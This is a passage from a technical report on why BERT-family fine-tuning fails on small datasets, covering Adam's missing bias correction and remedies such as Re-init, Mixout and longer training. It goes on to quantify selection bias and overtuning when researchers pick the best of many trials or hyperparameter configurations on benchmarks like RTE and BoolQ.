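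Mosbach and colleagues recorded the gradients during one failed and one successful RTE run. In the failed run, the gradients were large only in the top layers and almost vanished near the bottom. The successful run also began with small gradients, but they started to grow after about 70 steps and ended nearly 100 times larger than in the failed run. RoBERTa and ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, behaved the same way. This explains why failed runs forget only in the upper layers, the only ones that keep changing much. It also fits Du and Nguyen's observation that the weights of failed models had moved less from their pretrained values.

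The usual way to avoid vanishing gradients is to choose the scale of the starting weights carefully. That doesn't work here, because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, and changing them would discard what the model learned in pretraining. Mosbach and colleagues also mapped the training loss around the final weights of failed and successful runs on RTE, MRPC and CoLA. The failed runs ended in a region with a poor loss and little slope, separated by a barrier of higher loss from where the successful runs ended. This helps explain why a failed run doesn't recover, but not how it got there. The evidence about the cause comes from experiments that changed the optimizer.

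### Adam's bias correction

BERT's developers used a modified version of Adam, the most common optimizer for neural networks. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of the squared gradient. At step t, it updates them as follows:

m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change. Their usual values, 0.9 and 0.999, are also the defaults in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*. Adam moves each weight in proportion to m divided by the square root of v, so weights with large and small gradients change by similar amounts.

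Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) illustrates this with a gradient that always equals b. After t steps, m is (1 − β₁ᵗ)b instead of b, and v is (1 − β₂ᵗ)b² instead of b². After the first step, m has reached 10% of its proper value and v only 0.1%. The bias correction divides each average by the fraction it has reached, and Adam then updates the weight θ with the corrected values:

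m̂_t = m_t / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂_t = v_t / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − α m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

Here α is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. BERT's version skipped the first two of these lines and used m and v as they were. One might expect averages that are too small to produce updates that are too small. But v is in the denominator and falls much further short than m, so the updates become too large. Ignoring ε, the uncorrected update exceeds the corrected one by a factor of

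(1 − β₁ᵗ) / √(1 − β₂ᵗ)

At step 1, this ratio is 0.1 / 0.0316, or about 3.2. It rises to about 6.6 by step 12 because m quickly approaches its long-run value, then falls slowly because v takes a thousand steps or more to do the same.

An RTE run with a batch size of 16 has 156 steps per epoch and 468 in three epochs. The usual schedule raises the learning rate in a straight line over the first 10% of the steps, called the warmup, and then lowers it to zero. With a peak rate of 2e-5, the effect of leaving out the correction is as follows:

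| Step | Scheduled learning rate | Uncorrected update relative to corrected | Equivalent learning rate with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3e-7 | 3.2 times | 1.3e-6 |
| 10 | 4.3e-6 | 6.5 times | 2.8e-5 |
| 47 (end of warmup) | 2.0e-5 | 4.6 times | 9.3e-5 |
| 100 | 1.7e-5 | 3.2 times | 5.7e-5 |
| 234 | 1.1e-5 | 2.2 times | 2.4e-5 |
| 468 | 0 | 1.6 times | 0 |

The steps around the end of the warmup are probably the most harmful. A researcher who chose a learning rate of 2e-5 was in effect training at up to 9.3e-5, nearly twice the highest rate that BERT's developers recommended. The factor of 1.6 at the end of training hardly matters, because the scheduled rate has fallen to zero by then.

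The same formula explains why large datasets were safe. Three epochs on MNLI, an entailment dataset with about 392,000 training examples, take about 36,750 steps at a batch size of 32, and the error falls below 3% within the first tenth of those steps. Zhang and colleagues measured validation accuracy on the full MNLI data at 86.0% without the correction and 85.9% with it.

Mosbach and colleagues also ran their experiment with 1,000 examples without Adam's bias correction, which makes the results harder to interpret. Three epochs on 1,000 SciTail examples take only 189 steps, so the warmup ends at step 19, when uncorrected updates are 6.3 times too large. With as many steps as training on the full dataset, the warmup ends around step 443, when they are 1.7 times too large. The extra steps therefore gave the model more time to learn, but also lowered the effective peak learning rate from about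 1.3e-4 to 3.3e-5. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

RoBERTa benefited less from Adam's bias correction than BERT and ALBERT did, probably because Mosbach and colleagues trained it with a β₂ of 0.98. This makes v, the running average of squared gradients, approach its proper scale much faster after starting at zero, so uncorrected updates are at most about 1.55 times too large.

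Laing and Orvieto (2025), in *Simplifying Adam*, argue that the name "bias correction" is misleading because the standard derivation assumes that the average gradient stays about the same during the early steps, which is usually false. They call the correction a hidden learning-rate schedule, since its size depends only on the step number and Adam's two constants. When they pretrained a language model with 160 million weights, using a warmup and the usual constants, removing the correction did not worsen the best result but made the result more sensitive to the learning rate. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) also reports that the difference disappears as training goes on.

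These pretraining results are consistent with the failures in fine-tuning, which uses few steps and often a learning rate copied from an earlier paper. The early updates need to be small. The correction is one way to keep them small, and Mosbach and colleagues mention another, training for longer at a lower learning rate.

### Correction, longer training and new top layers

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large with and without the correction, using 50 seeds on each of four small tasks, for three epochs at a batch size of 32. Without the correction, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55%, which is near chance. Average training loss was also worse on all four tasks, so these models had failed to fit even their training examples. With the correction, the scores varied much less. In a separate set of 20 corrected trials, RTE accuracy averaged 69.5% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.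 A single run at chance level would have raised the standard deviation to about 4, so probably none failed. They recommended running only five or ten trials with the corrected optimizer.

They then tried two further changes. The first was to train for longer, with the number of steps chosen on validation data. The second, which they call Re-init, was to discard the pretrained weights in the top one to six layers and replace them with random ones before fine-tuning. They also replaced the pooler, a small layer between the top of the network and the output layer. The idea behind it is that the top layers of BERT have become too specialised in predicting hidden words. These are average test scores over 20 seeds, all with the corrected optimizer:

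| Task | Ordinary, 3 epochs | Re-init, 3 epochs | Ordinary, longer | Re-init, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 69.5 ± 2.5 | 72.6 ± 1.6 | 72.3 ± 1.9 | 73.1 ± 1.3 |
| CoLA | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 63.9 ± 1.9 | 62.4 ± 1.7 | 61.9 ± 2.3 |
| MNLI, 1,000 examples | 52.2 ± 4.2 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 68.8 ± 0.5 |

On RTE, the two changes together add 3.6 points, which is only five more right answers on the 139 questions in the test half of the validation set. The MNLI result is much stronger, with either change adding more than 14 points. Three epochs on 1,000 MNLI examples are only 96 steps. These trials already used the correction, so extra steps also help for reasons other than the faulty optimizer.

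Re-init helps little once training is long enough, adding less than a point on RTE and slightly lowering the score on CoLA. Zhang and colleagues found that the top layers' weights moved less during training when they started from random values, which suggests that training had less pretraining to undo. Replacing too many layers removed useful general knowledge, and the best number differed between tasks. Longer training is the simpler remedy because Re-init adds another hyperparameter to tune on a small validation set.

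Mosbach and colleagues recommended a fixed recipe for small datasets: Adam with the correction, a learning rate of 2e-5, a warmup over the first tenth of the steps, and 20 epochs. On RTE, this is 3,120 steps. With such a long schedule, even an uncorrected optimizer would reach a real peak of only about 3.9e-5, which helps to explain why longer training can make up for the missing correction. They compared the recipe with BERT's original settings and with Mixout:

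| Method | RTE mean | RTE standard deviation | RTE best | CoLA mean | CoLA standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.5 | 45.6 | 25.6 |
| Mixout | 65.3 | 7.9 | 74.4 | 51.9 | 20.9 |
| Correction and 20 epochs | 67.3 | 2.7 | 71.1 | 62.1 | 1.8 |

A standard deviation can be misleading without the average, as the first row shows. The original settings look more stable on RTE than Mixout, but only because most runs failed. Their average of 50.9% is below the majority-class score and far worse than in Zhang and colleagues' trials, where about half the uncorrected runs learned the task. A failure rate measured in one set-up may therefore not hold in another that looks almost the same.

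### Mixout and intermediate-task training with the corrected optimizer

Mixout is a variation on dropout, a common technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training. At each step, Mixout picks neurons at random with probability p and temporarily replaces their outgoing weights with the pretrained values. Lee and colleagues proved that, for a loss shaped like a bowl, the average loss under Mixout is at least the ordinary loss plus a penalty of

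c p / (2(1 − p)) × ‖w − u‖²

where w stands for the current weights, u for the pretrained ones, and c for how steeply the bowl curves. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 makes this penalty almost four times as strong. The loss of a real network isn't bowl-shaped, so the proof only motivates the method.

In the Mixout experiments, using Mixout with p = 0.7 cut the number of failed CoLA runs from seven in 20 to one. On RTE, combining Mixout with a penalty on drift from the pretrained weights raised the average from 56.5% to 65.3%, while the best of 20 runs rose only from 73.6% to 74.4%. Most of the benefit therefore came from preventing failures, which a corrected optimizer also does.

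Mixout's advantage almost disappeared when Zhang and colleagues retested it with the corrected optimizer. In the original experiments, Mixout with p = 0.8 had raised the average score on MRPC by 5.6 points, from 83.4 to 89.0, and on STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are, by 7 points, from 82.4 to 89.4. In the retest, ordinary fine-tuning scored 90.8 on MRPC and 89.0 on STS-B, while Mixout scored 90.4 and 89.2. The two studies scored their models on different questions, so their results are not directly comparable. The penalty on drift also made no noticeable difference in the retest.

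Mosbach and colleagues' comparison is less direct. Their average and best scores for Mixout match, to the decimal, those Lee and colleagues reported for the version with p = 0.7 and the added penalty, so they appear to come from the original 20 trials with the uncorrected optimizer. Other versions of Mixout in Lee and colleagues' paper averaged about 58 on CoLA, well above the 51.9 in the table. The comparison shows that the new recipe beats Mixout as published, but Zhang and colleagues' retest is better evidence that Mixout adds little to a corrected optimizer.

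Intermediate-task training remained much more useful with the corrected optimizer. Phang and colleagues' method trains BERT on a large labelled dataset before the small one. Training on MNLI beforehand raised the average RTE score from 69.5% to 81.8%. The gains were smaller on MRPC (1.0 point), CoLA (0.9) and STS-B (0.2). RTE benefits most because MNLI is nearly the same task with over 150 times as many examples. This gain comes mainly from the extra data, which a better optimizer can't replace.

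The method also reduces failures, seemingly without relying on the correction. Phang and colleagues restarted the optimizer before the second round, which reset its running averages to zero and made the early updates as oversized as before, yet far fewer runs failed. The first round probably leaves the upper layers in a better state for classification, as Re-init does more crudely. The choice of intermediate task matters, though. When Phang and colleagues first trained BERT on 600,000 sentences to detect which ones had swapped words, the best RTE score in 20 trials fell from 70.0% to 59.6%.

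### Equal training loss, different accuracy

Even when no run fails, scores vary. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned 450 BERT models on RTE with different seeds and settings. Models with almost the same final training loss had clearly different validation accuracies. Further training did not close the gap, but it also did not reduce validation accuracy, even when the training loss was as low as 0.00001.

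A training loss near zero means only that the model fits its 2,490 training examples. Many sets of weights can fit those examples yet give different answers to new questions, and the seed affects which set a run reaches. Zhang and colleagues repeated a smaller version of Dodge and colleagues' seed grid with the corrected optimizer and found that the starting weights and the data order still contributed about equally.

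The recommended recipe leaves a standard deviation of 2.7 points on RTE, partly because the validation set has few questions. Chance in the choice of questions would alone produce a standard deviation of 1.6 points, about a third of the variance, according to the estimate based on Du and Nguyen's disagreement rate. Much of the rest probably reflects real differences in how well the models generalise, which no known change to the optimizer removes.

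### Defaults and failures in 2025 and 2026

Current software includes the correction by default, and according to Laing and Orvieto, practical implementations of Adam universally do so. Zhang and colleagues date the change in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library, to July 2019, almost a year before either paper appeared. The library later phased out its own version of the optimizer and directed users to PyTorch's, according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *Huggingface transformers longformer optimizer warning AdamW*. Hugging Face's *Optimizers and schedulers* now lists a PyTorch implementation of AdamW, a common variant of Adam, as the default, with a linearly decreasing learning rate.

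The correction doesn't prevent failures in every model. Zhang and colleagues used it to fine-tune RoBERTa-large on RTE for 2,036 steps at a learning rate of 2e-5, and still got an average of 78.2% with a standard deviation of 12.1 points. Three or four failed runs out of 20 would produce about those numbers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* found its large spread on RTE with the same model and learning rate, and the spread disappeared at half that rate. Two independent studies thus suggest that 2e-5 is too high for RoBERTa-large on this task, even with long training. In Zhang and colleagues' trials, Re-init cut the standard deviation to 1.4 points and raised the average to 83.5%.

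In October 2026, Choi, Kang and Ahn published the largest recent count of bad runs, in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*. They trained nine models, from BERT-base to the 14-billion-weight Qwen3-14B, to detect made-up answers to questions. They repeated each of 36 set-ups 59 times and counted how often the accuracy, averaged over the two labels, fell below 70%. A run below 70% has not necessarily failed, since guessing scores 50%. With 500 training examples, RoBERTa-base fell below 70% in 46 of 59 runs but never below 50%. Many of those 46 runs had probably not trained for long enough.

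RoBERTa-large behaved differently. With 2,000 training examples, most of its runs reached about 97%, but 12 of the 59 fell below 70%, several of them close to chance. Choi and colleagues trained this model for 120 steps regardless of dataset size, and with 500 examples, 13 of 59 runs fell below 70%. Four times as much data made almost no difference when the number of steps stayed the same, which supports Mosbach and colleagues' point about dataset size. These set-ups had no warmup and very few steps, so the failures are what the 2020 papers would predict.

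BERT-base had no bad runs on the original task but 20 out of 29 on a related task that used dialogue. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the change of data, but they also shortened training from 120 steps to 75, which could by itself have caused some of the failures.

Larger models can fail too. Mistral-7B, an open seven-billion-weight model, failed in 21% of runs under one set-up and 2% under another with a lower learning rate and longer training. The second set-up also used a different prompt and trained more of the added weights, so the schedule may not explain the whole difference. When Qwen3-14B was trained to write answers instead of judging them, it matched the reference answer 75% of the time on average, but in one run in 59 it did so less than 30% of the time. The low run that Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw in a 35-billion-weight model was milder. The model still reasoned entirely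 in Greek and at about the same length, so a quick look at its output would not have revealed the problem.

Choi and colleagues surveyed 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face and found that none of their descriptions gave a failure rate. In one description, the developers mentioned discarding a run with a different learning rate that had collapsed to chance level.

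## How searching more can raise validation scores and lower test scores

After preventing failed runs, a researcher still has to choose among the trials that worked, and usually keeps the one with the highest validation score. The selection bias in that score depends on the number of trials, the number of questions and how often the trained models disagree. More trials raise the best validation score, but their effect on test accuracy depends on whether the extra trials are as good as the earlier ones.

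### Comparing two models on the same questions

The standard error of 2.8 points for a single RTE score overstates the uncertainty in comparing two models on the same 277 questions, because an easy set of questions raises both scores. Subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared effect, so the difference depends only on the questions that exactly one model gets right.

Let b be the share of questions that only model A gets right, c the share that only model B gets right, and d = b + c. The difference in accuracy is b − c. On any one question the difference is 1, −1 or 0, so its square is 1 on a share d of the questions and 0 on the rest. With n questions, the standard error of the difference is therefore

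SE of the difference = √( (d − (b − c)²) / n ) ≈ √( d / n )

The approximation is exact for equally accurate models and close for models with similar scores. When two models disagree on a task with two possible answers, one of them must be right, so d equals the pairwise disagreement rate.

If two models disagree on 10% of the 277 RTE questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 1.9 points. That is about half the 3.9 points it would be if the two models had 70% accuracy and were each scored on a separate set of 277 questions.

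*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes McNemar's test, the standard significance test for comparing two models, A and B, on the same questions. The test statistic is the number of questions only A gets right minus the number only B gets right, squared and then divided by the number of questions that only one of them gets right. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the models disagree in this way on 10% of questions, one needs a lead of about 11 questions on RTE (4 points), 7 on WSC (7 points) or 36 on BoolQ (1.1 points). These thresholds apply only to two models chosen in advance. They are too low for the best of twenty trials, because picking the highest of twenty scores favors trials that did well by chance.

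### The best of k equally good trials

Suppose k trials have the same true accuracy. Each validation score then includes some luck shared by all the models and some specific to that model. The model-specific luck has variance d / 2n, half the variance of the difference between two scores. This gives the formula used earlier to estimate the luck in Dodge and colleagues' best score.

The shared luck moves every score equally and has no influence on which trial wins. The winner is simply the trial with the most luck of its own. If m is the average of the highest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner's score overstates its true accuracy on average by

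selection bias = m × √( d / 2n )

The value of m is 1.16 for 5 trials, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. For 20 trials on RTE with 10% disagreement, √(0.10 / 554) is 1.34 points, and multiplying by 1.87 gives a bias of 2.5 points. The same disagreement rate gives these values for all three tasks:

| Task | SE of the difference between two models | Bias, best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
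|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (277 questions) | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| WSC (104) | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| BoolQ (3,270) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Five trials produce nearly half as much bias as a hundred, so even a researcher who restarts only a few times should expect an inflated validation score on RTE or WSC.

Measured disagreement rates are not far from the round figure of 10%. On RTE, Du and Nguyen found rates between 10.0%, with new top layers, and 17.9%, with a penalty on drift from the pretrained weights. At these rates, the bias for 20 trials would be between 2.5 and 3.4 points. The rate on CoLA was 7.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues measured 5.2% for RoBERTa on BoolQ, which would lower the bias there from 0.7 to 0.5 points. In all these cases the trials differed only in their seeds. Trials with different learning rates or numbers of epochs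 probably disagree more.

Using the ordinary standard error of 2.8 points instead would give a bias of 5.1 points for the best of 20 on RTE, about twice the correct figure. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) proved more generally that the more similar a group of models is, the less trying many of them can inflate the best score. Among the 66 image classifiers it examined, two classifiers were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Models from a large hyperparameter search were about as similar.

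The formula rests on several assumptions:

- All the trials are equally accurate. Failed runs can't win, so if half of 20 trials fail, the bias is that of the best of 10.
- Each trial has one score. Keeping the best of several checkpoints per trial adds more chances to be lucky, though fewer than the number of checkpoints suggests, because neighbouring checkpoints give similar answers.
- Mistakes on different questions are independent. They probably aren't on WSC, so the true bias there is likely to be larger.
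- The scores follow a normal distribution. This is reasonable for RTE and BoolQ but rough for WSC, where one standard deviation of a model's own luck is only about two questions.

The result is also an average over possible validation sets. With 70% accuracy and 10% disagreement, about three-quarters of the sampling variance on RTE is shared between runs. This shared error averages out over many validation sets, but researchers all use the same 277 questions. If these happen to be easy, every published score on them is too high, including the score of a model trained only once.

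### Measurements of the bias

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect on RTE with eight pretrained models. For each model, they re-split the data 30 times and trained 30 randomly drawn configurations on each split. They then picked one configuration by its validation score and another by its test score, and compared the two on the test set. Choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by an average of 1.8 points across the eight models, ranging from 1.3 points for RoBERTa-base to 2.8 points for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

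Their RTE test sets had about 509 questions. For the best of 30 trials on a set of that size, the formula gives 2.0 points with 10% disagreement and 2.4 points with 13.8%. The measured average is slightly lower, as expected, because the configurations were not equally good. The learning rates ranged from 5e-6 to 1e-4, and when one configuration is clearly the best, both ways of choosing tend to lead to it. On the official validation set of 277 questions, a gap of 1.8 points would grow to about 2.4.

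This inflation matters less when every model is treated the same way. Averaged over the 30 divisions, the eight models ranked in the same order on RTE whether the researchers chose configurations on the validation or the test questions. When they chose on the test questions for only one model at a time, five of the eight moved up the ranking. A comparison is therefore misleading mainly when one method has had more trials, or when its best validation score is compared with another method's test score.

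The identical order also depends on averaging across several splits of the data. Within a single split, an average of 2.5 of the 28 pairs of models swapped order, even when the researchers treated every model alike. Most published comparisons use only one split.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found a smaller bias in a different setting. They discovered that their program, which automatically chooses and tunes models for tabular data, had been choosing models by their test scores. In a corrected version, they recorded the scores that the old and new selection methods would each have reported. Selecting on the test set inflated scores by an average of 0.11 points after two candidates, 0.13 after ten and 0.27 after eighty, although few searches reached eighty. A calculation from the standard error of a single model had given an upper bound of 1.30 points.

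Zhang and Zhao attribute most of this difference to the luck that candidates share when they answer the same questions, but part of it has other causes. Their bound used an approximation, √(2 ln k), that is about a quarter too high for 40 candidates. Their candidates also included very different kinds of model, so there was often a clear winner. Choosing on the test set gained nothing on two-thirds of the datasets and 3.25 points on one. Twenty seeds of one configuration are much closer in quality than a random forest and a linear model are, so the bias from restarting BERT is probably nearer to the formula's estimate than to 0.27 points.

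### Why test accuracy can fall

Selection bias makes the best validation score misleadingly high, but it does not by itself make the chosen model worse. If all the trials are equally good, the top one is only the luckiest, so running more trials keeps raising the best validation score while the expected test score stays the same.

If the trials differ in true accuracy, running more of them should raise both the validation and test scores. Suppose that true accuracy on RTE varies between trials with a standard deviation of 1.34 points, and that chance adds variation of the same size to each model's validation score. The best of 20 trials would then score about 3.5 points above the average on the validation set. Half of that gap would come from higher true accuracy, so the test score would rise by about 1.8 points.

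For the expected test score to fall, the extra trials generally have to be worse than the earlier ones. For example, a researcher might start with a configuration from earlier work that has a true accuracy of 75% on RTE, then add 20 alternatives that each have a true accuracy of 73%. Any one alternative would usually lose to the original, but together they have 20 chances to beat it by luck. With the same amount of luck as before, the original gets the best validation score only about 37% of the time. The average best validation score rises from 75.0% to 75.9%, while the expected true accuracy of the selected configuration falls from 75.0% to 73.7%. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) calls this kind of loss overtuning.

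On BoolQ, at the same disagreement rate, the model-specific noise in validation scores has a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points. A model that is truly two points better than 20 others would almost always still score highest, so a wide search is much safer there.

### Resampling fifty trained models

Zhang and colleagues used the 50 BERT-large models they had trained for each task to see how the test score changes with the number of trials. To imitate a researcher who runs k trials, they drew k of the 50 models at random, allowing repeats, kept the one that did best on the validation half of the data and recorded its score on the test half. They did this 1,000 times and averaged the test scores. This technique, called bootstrapping, let them measure the effect of different numbers of trials without training thousands of models.

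As k grew, the expected validation score kept rising, but the expected test score eventually fell. Zhang and colleagues concluded that running too many trials can overfit the validation set, so they advise running only five or ten.

Arithmetic supports part of that advice. The uncorrected optimizer fails in 48% of trials on RTE, so the probability that all of a researcher's trials fail is 0.48⁵, or 2.5%, with five trials and less than 0.1% with ten. Running more than ten adds almost no protection against failure. Failures are rare with the corrected optimizer, so even five trials may be more than a researcher needs to get one that succeeds.

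The later fall in the test score is harder to interpret. All 50 models had the same configuration and differed only in their seeds, so a model drawn late is no worse on average than one drawn early. The expected test score should therefore level off or keep rising slowly. Jordan's 1,000 trials of BERT-base on MRPC fit this expectation, since the trials with the best validation scores were about average on the test set.

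The curve may also fall because the pool of models is small. As k grows, the simulated searches select the same few models more and more often. With 50 draws, the model with the best validation score is among them 64% of the time. The right-hand end of the curve therefore depends heavily on the test scores of one or two models. If those models happened to do badly on the test half, the curve would fall even if extra trials did not generally lower test scores.

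The small test sets make such an accident likely. RTE's test half has 139 questions, so each is worth 0.7 points. At the 13.8% disagreement Du and Nguyen found, the test scores of equally good models would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Repeating the simulation 1,000 times smooths the curve but adds no models or questions. The test halves of CoLA (521 questions) and STS-B (690) are larger, but the winner still comes from a pool of 50.

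Five or ten trials is still a sensible number, but the experiment is weak evidence that running more restarts, even fifty, makes the chosen model worse.

### Automated search against a recommended grid

A search over hyperparameters is riskier than repeated restarts, because it can move from good configurations to worse ones. Liu and Wang (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameter Optimization for Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Models*, compared automated search with grid search, which tries every combination in a short list of recommended settings. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and Electra, another successor to BERT, on GLUE tasks, and tested three automated methods:

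- random search, which draws configurations at random from a range of settings;
- ASHA, which starts many trials and repeatedly stops the weakest ones early;
- ASHA combined with Bayesian optimization, which uses the scores so far to decide which configuration to try next.

With the same computing time, the automated methods often failed to beat grid search. Liu and Wang attributed these failures to too little time and overfitting. They counted a search as overfitting if its chosen model had a higher validation score than grid search's model but a lower test score. They tried to fix the failures by giving the search more time and restricting it to a smaller range of settings.

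Neither remedy worked in their RTE example:

| Search on RTE | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended grid | 84.1% | 76.8% |
| Automated search, average | 82.2% | 75.6% |
| Automated search with four times the time, average | 83.9% | 74.6% |
| Random search in the smallest search space | 84.8% | 75.3% |

Quadrupling the search time raised the average validation score by 1.7 points and lowered the average test score by 1.0. With the extra time, random search in the smallest space scored higher than grid search on the validation set but still scored lower on the test set.

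Random search led by only two of the 277 validation questions, which is too few to show that its model was better. If the two models had answered 10% of the questions differently, or about 28, McNemar's test would give a value of 0.14, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

The grid's model got about 45 more of the test set's 3,000 questions right. This difference would be significant if the models disagreed on fewer than about 17.5% of the questions, which is likely, so the grid's model was probably better. Card and colleagues estimated that an experiment on RTE's test set has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1.2 points between models near 92% accuracy. Less accurate models disagree more often, and with 10% disagreement the true difference must be about 1.6 points to give the same chance of detection. When an experiment has little chance of detecting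 a true difference, the significant differences it does find tend to be exaggerated, so the true gap here may be smaller than 1.5 points.

### How much the comparison proves about overfitting

Liu and Wang counted overfitting in 9 of 72 searches with Electra (12.5%) and 11 of 45 with RoBERTa (24%). If the search and the grid produced equally good models, the search would have the higher validation score about half the time and the lower test score about half the time. If those two results were also independent, about a quarter of searches would count as overfitting by chance, or about 18 with Electra and 11 with RoBERTa.

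The counts are therefore no higher than we would expect by chance if the methods were equally good. They do not rule out a harmful effect either, because a search that ran out of time and scored below the grid on the validation set could not count as overfitting, however badly it did on the test set. It would be more informative to take only the searches that beat the grid on the validation set and measure what share of them scored below it on the test set. A share well above half would suggest that a search with a higher validation score than the grid is likely to have a lower test score.

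Another source of uncertainty is that Liu and Wang trained every model with seed 42, so they never measured how much a configuration's score depended on the seed. The best configuration may have been good in general or only with seed 42, in which case its advantage would disappear when it was retrained with a different seed. Schneider and colleagues describe earlier findings that configurations tuned on very few seeds often do poorly with new ones. The grid search has the same problem, because its winner was also trained with only one seed, but a longer search has more chances to find a configuration that does well only with that seed.

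Each search was also run only three times. If one model scored three points below the other two on the test set, it would lower the average by one point, which is the entire decline that followed the increase in search time.

The grid may also have benefited from earlier tuning. Recommended settings usually come from a model's developers, and the developers of BERT and RoBERTa chose theirs using GLUE's validation data. If these grids were chosen the same way, a large earlier search had already removed most of the bad configurations, and the comparison doesn't count that search. The automated methods had to explore a wider range from the start. This resembles the example of one good configuration and 20 worse challengers, and would explain how a short grid search could do better than a long automated one.

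Despite that advantage, the result is useful to researchers fine-tuning a well-known model, because the recommended grid is available to them. The RTE example suggests starting there. The comparison is much less useful for a new model or an unusual task without a tested grid. It also doesn't show that the grid's validation scores are unbiased, since the grid's developers may have chosen the settings partly because they worked well on the same questions.

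Finally, GLUE's validation and test questions may differ in kind. In the RTE example, the grid's model scored 7.3 points lower on the test set than on the validation set. Even the best of 20 equally good trials would be expected to lose only about 2.5 points. The remaining drop of nearly 5 points is more than twice the standard deviation of the luck that all models share on this validation set. The test questions are probably harder, as the drop in Phang and colleagues' BERT scores also suggested. Harder questions would lower both models' scores but not necessarily change their order. If the test set also had a different mix of questions, however, the best configuration for one set might not be best for the other.

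Liu and Wang tested this possibility on QNLI by re-splitting the data and checking how well validation scores matched test scores. They used only the four best trials, and neither correlation they report is statistically significant. With four trials, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to reach significance, so this check was unlikely to settle the question. Fregonara and colleagues avoided a systematic difference between the two sets by drawing the validation and test questions at random from the same pool. Their RTE scores were still inflated by 1.8 points on average, so selection bias does not depend on any difference between GLUE's official sets.

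## Hyperparameter search on BoolQ measured against a hidden test set

Liu and Wang's comparison on RTE reported only the final result of each search. Checking whether a search found a better model and later discarded it requires recording the test score of every configuration that ranked best on validation at any point, and keeping those scores hidden from the search. BoolQ has enough labelled questions to set several thousand aside as a hidden test set.

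### Meta-overfitting and overtuning

The configuration with the best validation score so far is called the incumbent. Let c_t be the incumbent after t trials, V(c) its validation accuracy and T(c) its true accuracy, which a large test set can estimate. Schneider and colleagues define two quantities. They work with error rates, but in terms of accuracy the definitions are:

meta-overfitting = V(c_t) − T(c_t)

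overtuning = max( T(c_1), …, T(c_t) ) − T(c_t)

Meta-overfitting is the amount by which the winner's validation score overstates its accuracy. Overtuning is the accuracy lost because the search replaced an earlier incumbent with a worse one. In this invented example, two searches of five trials have the same validation scores and differ only in the true accuracy of the last configuration:

| Trial | Validation accuracy | New incumbent? | True accuracy, search A | True accuracy, search B |
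|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | yes | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| 2 | 69.0 | no | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| 3 | 72.0 | yes | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | no | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| 5 | 74.0 | yes | 71.0 | 69.0 |

Both searches end with trial 5. In search A, meta-overfitting is 74.0 − 71.0 = 3.0 points, but overtuning is zero because no earlier incumbent scored above 71.0. In search B, meta-overfitting is 5.0 points and overtuning is 70.0 − 69.0 = 1.0 point, so stopping after trial 3 would have given a better model.

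Trial 4 has the highest test accuracy in both searches, but it never led on validation accuracy, so it doesn't count towards overtuning. Test regret, the gap in test accuracy between the selected configuration and the best of all trials, is 0.5 points in search A and 2.5 in search B.

Only overtuning makes the chosen model worse than one the search had already found. A search uses validation scores only to rank configurations, so it would make the same choice if every score were three points too high. Meta-overfitting matters to anyone who reads the validation score as an estimate of accuracy. The two are connected, because a search with exactly correct validation scores would never replace an incumbent with a worse configuration.

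A search can have low overtuning and still end with a poor result. A search with a single trial has no overtuning by definition. Schneider and colleagues compare a single-trial search that ends with a 35% error rate with a ten-trial search that reaches 20% but ends at 22%. The ten-trial search has two percentage points of overtuning, but its final error rate is 13 points lower.

### How common overtuning is

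Schneider and colleagues looked for overtuning in seven published collections of search records that include both validation and test scores. Most of the records come from tabular data, with models such as gradient-boosted trees and small neural networks, and not from fine-tuned language models. To compare searches on different scales, they divided overtuning by the largest improvement that any incumbent had made over the first configuration:

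relative overtuning = overtuning / ( max( T(c_1), …, T(c_t) ) − T(c_1) )

In search B, the ratio of loss to gain is 1.0 / 1.5, so the search lost two-thirds of what it had gained. A ratio above 1, which they call severe, means the final configuration is worse than the first one tried.

About 60% of the searches had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain. About 10% had severe overtuning. Rates varied widely across collections. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some and more than 15% had severe overtuning.

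These percentages exclude the 38.5% of searches in which no incumbent improved on the first configuration by at least 0.001 (0.1 points of accuracy). The exclusion is reasonable because the ratio is unstable or undefined for those searches, but it also leaves out of the 10% every search in which all the later incumbents were worse than the first. The finite test sets cause an error in the other direction. When two incumbents are equally good, the earlier one will score higher on the test set about half the time, and the difference counts as overtuning. This probably explains some of the mild cases.

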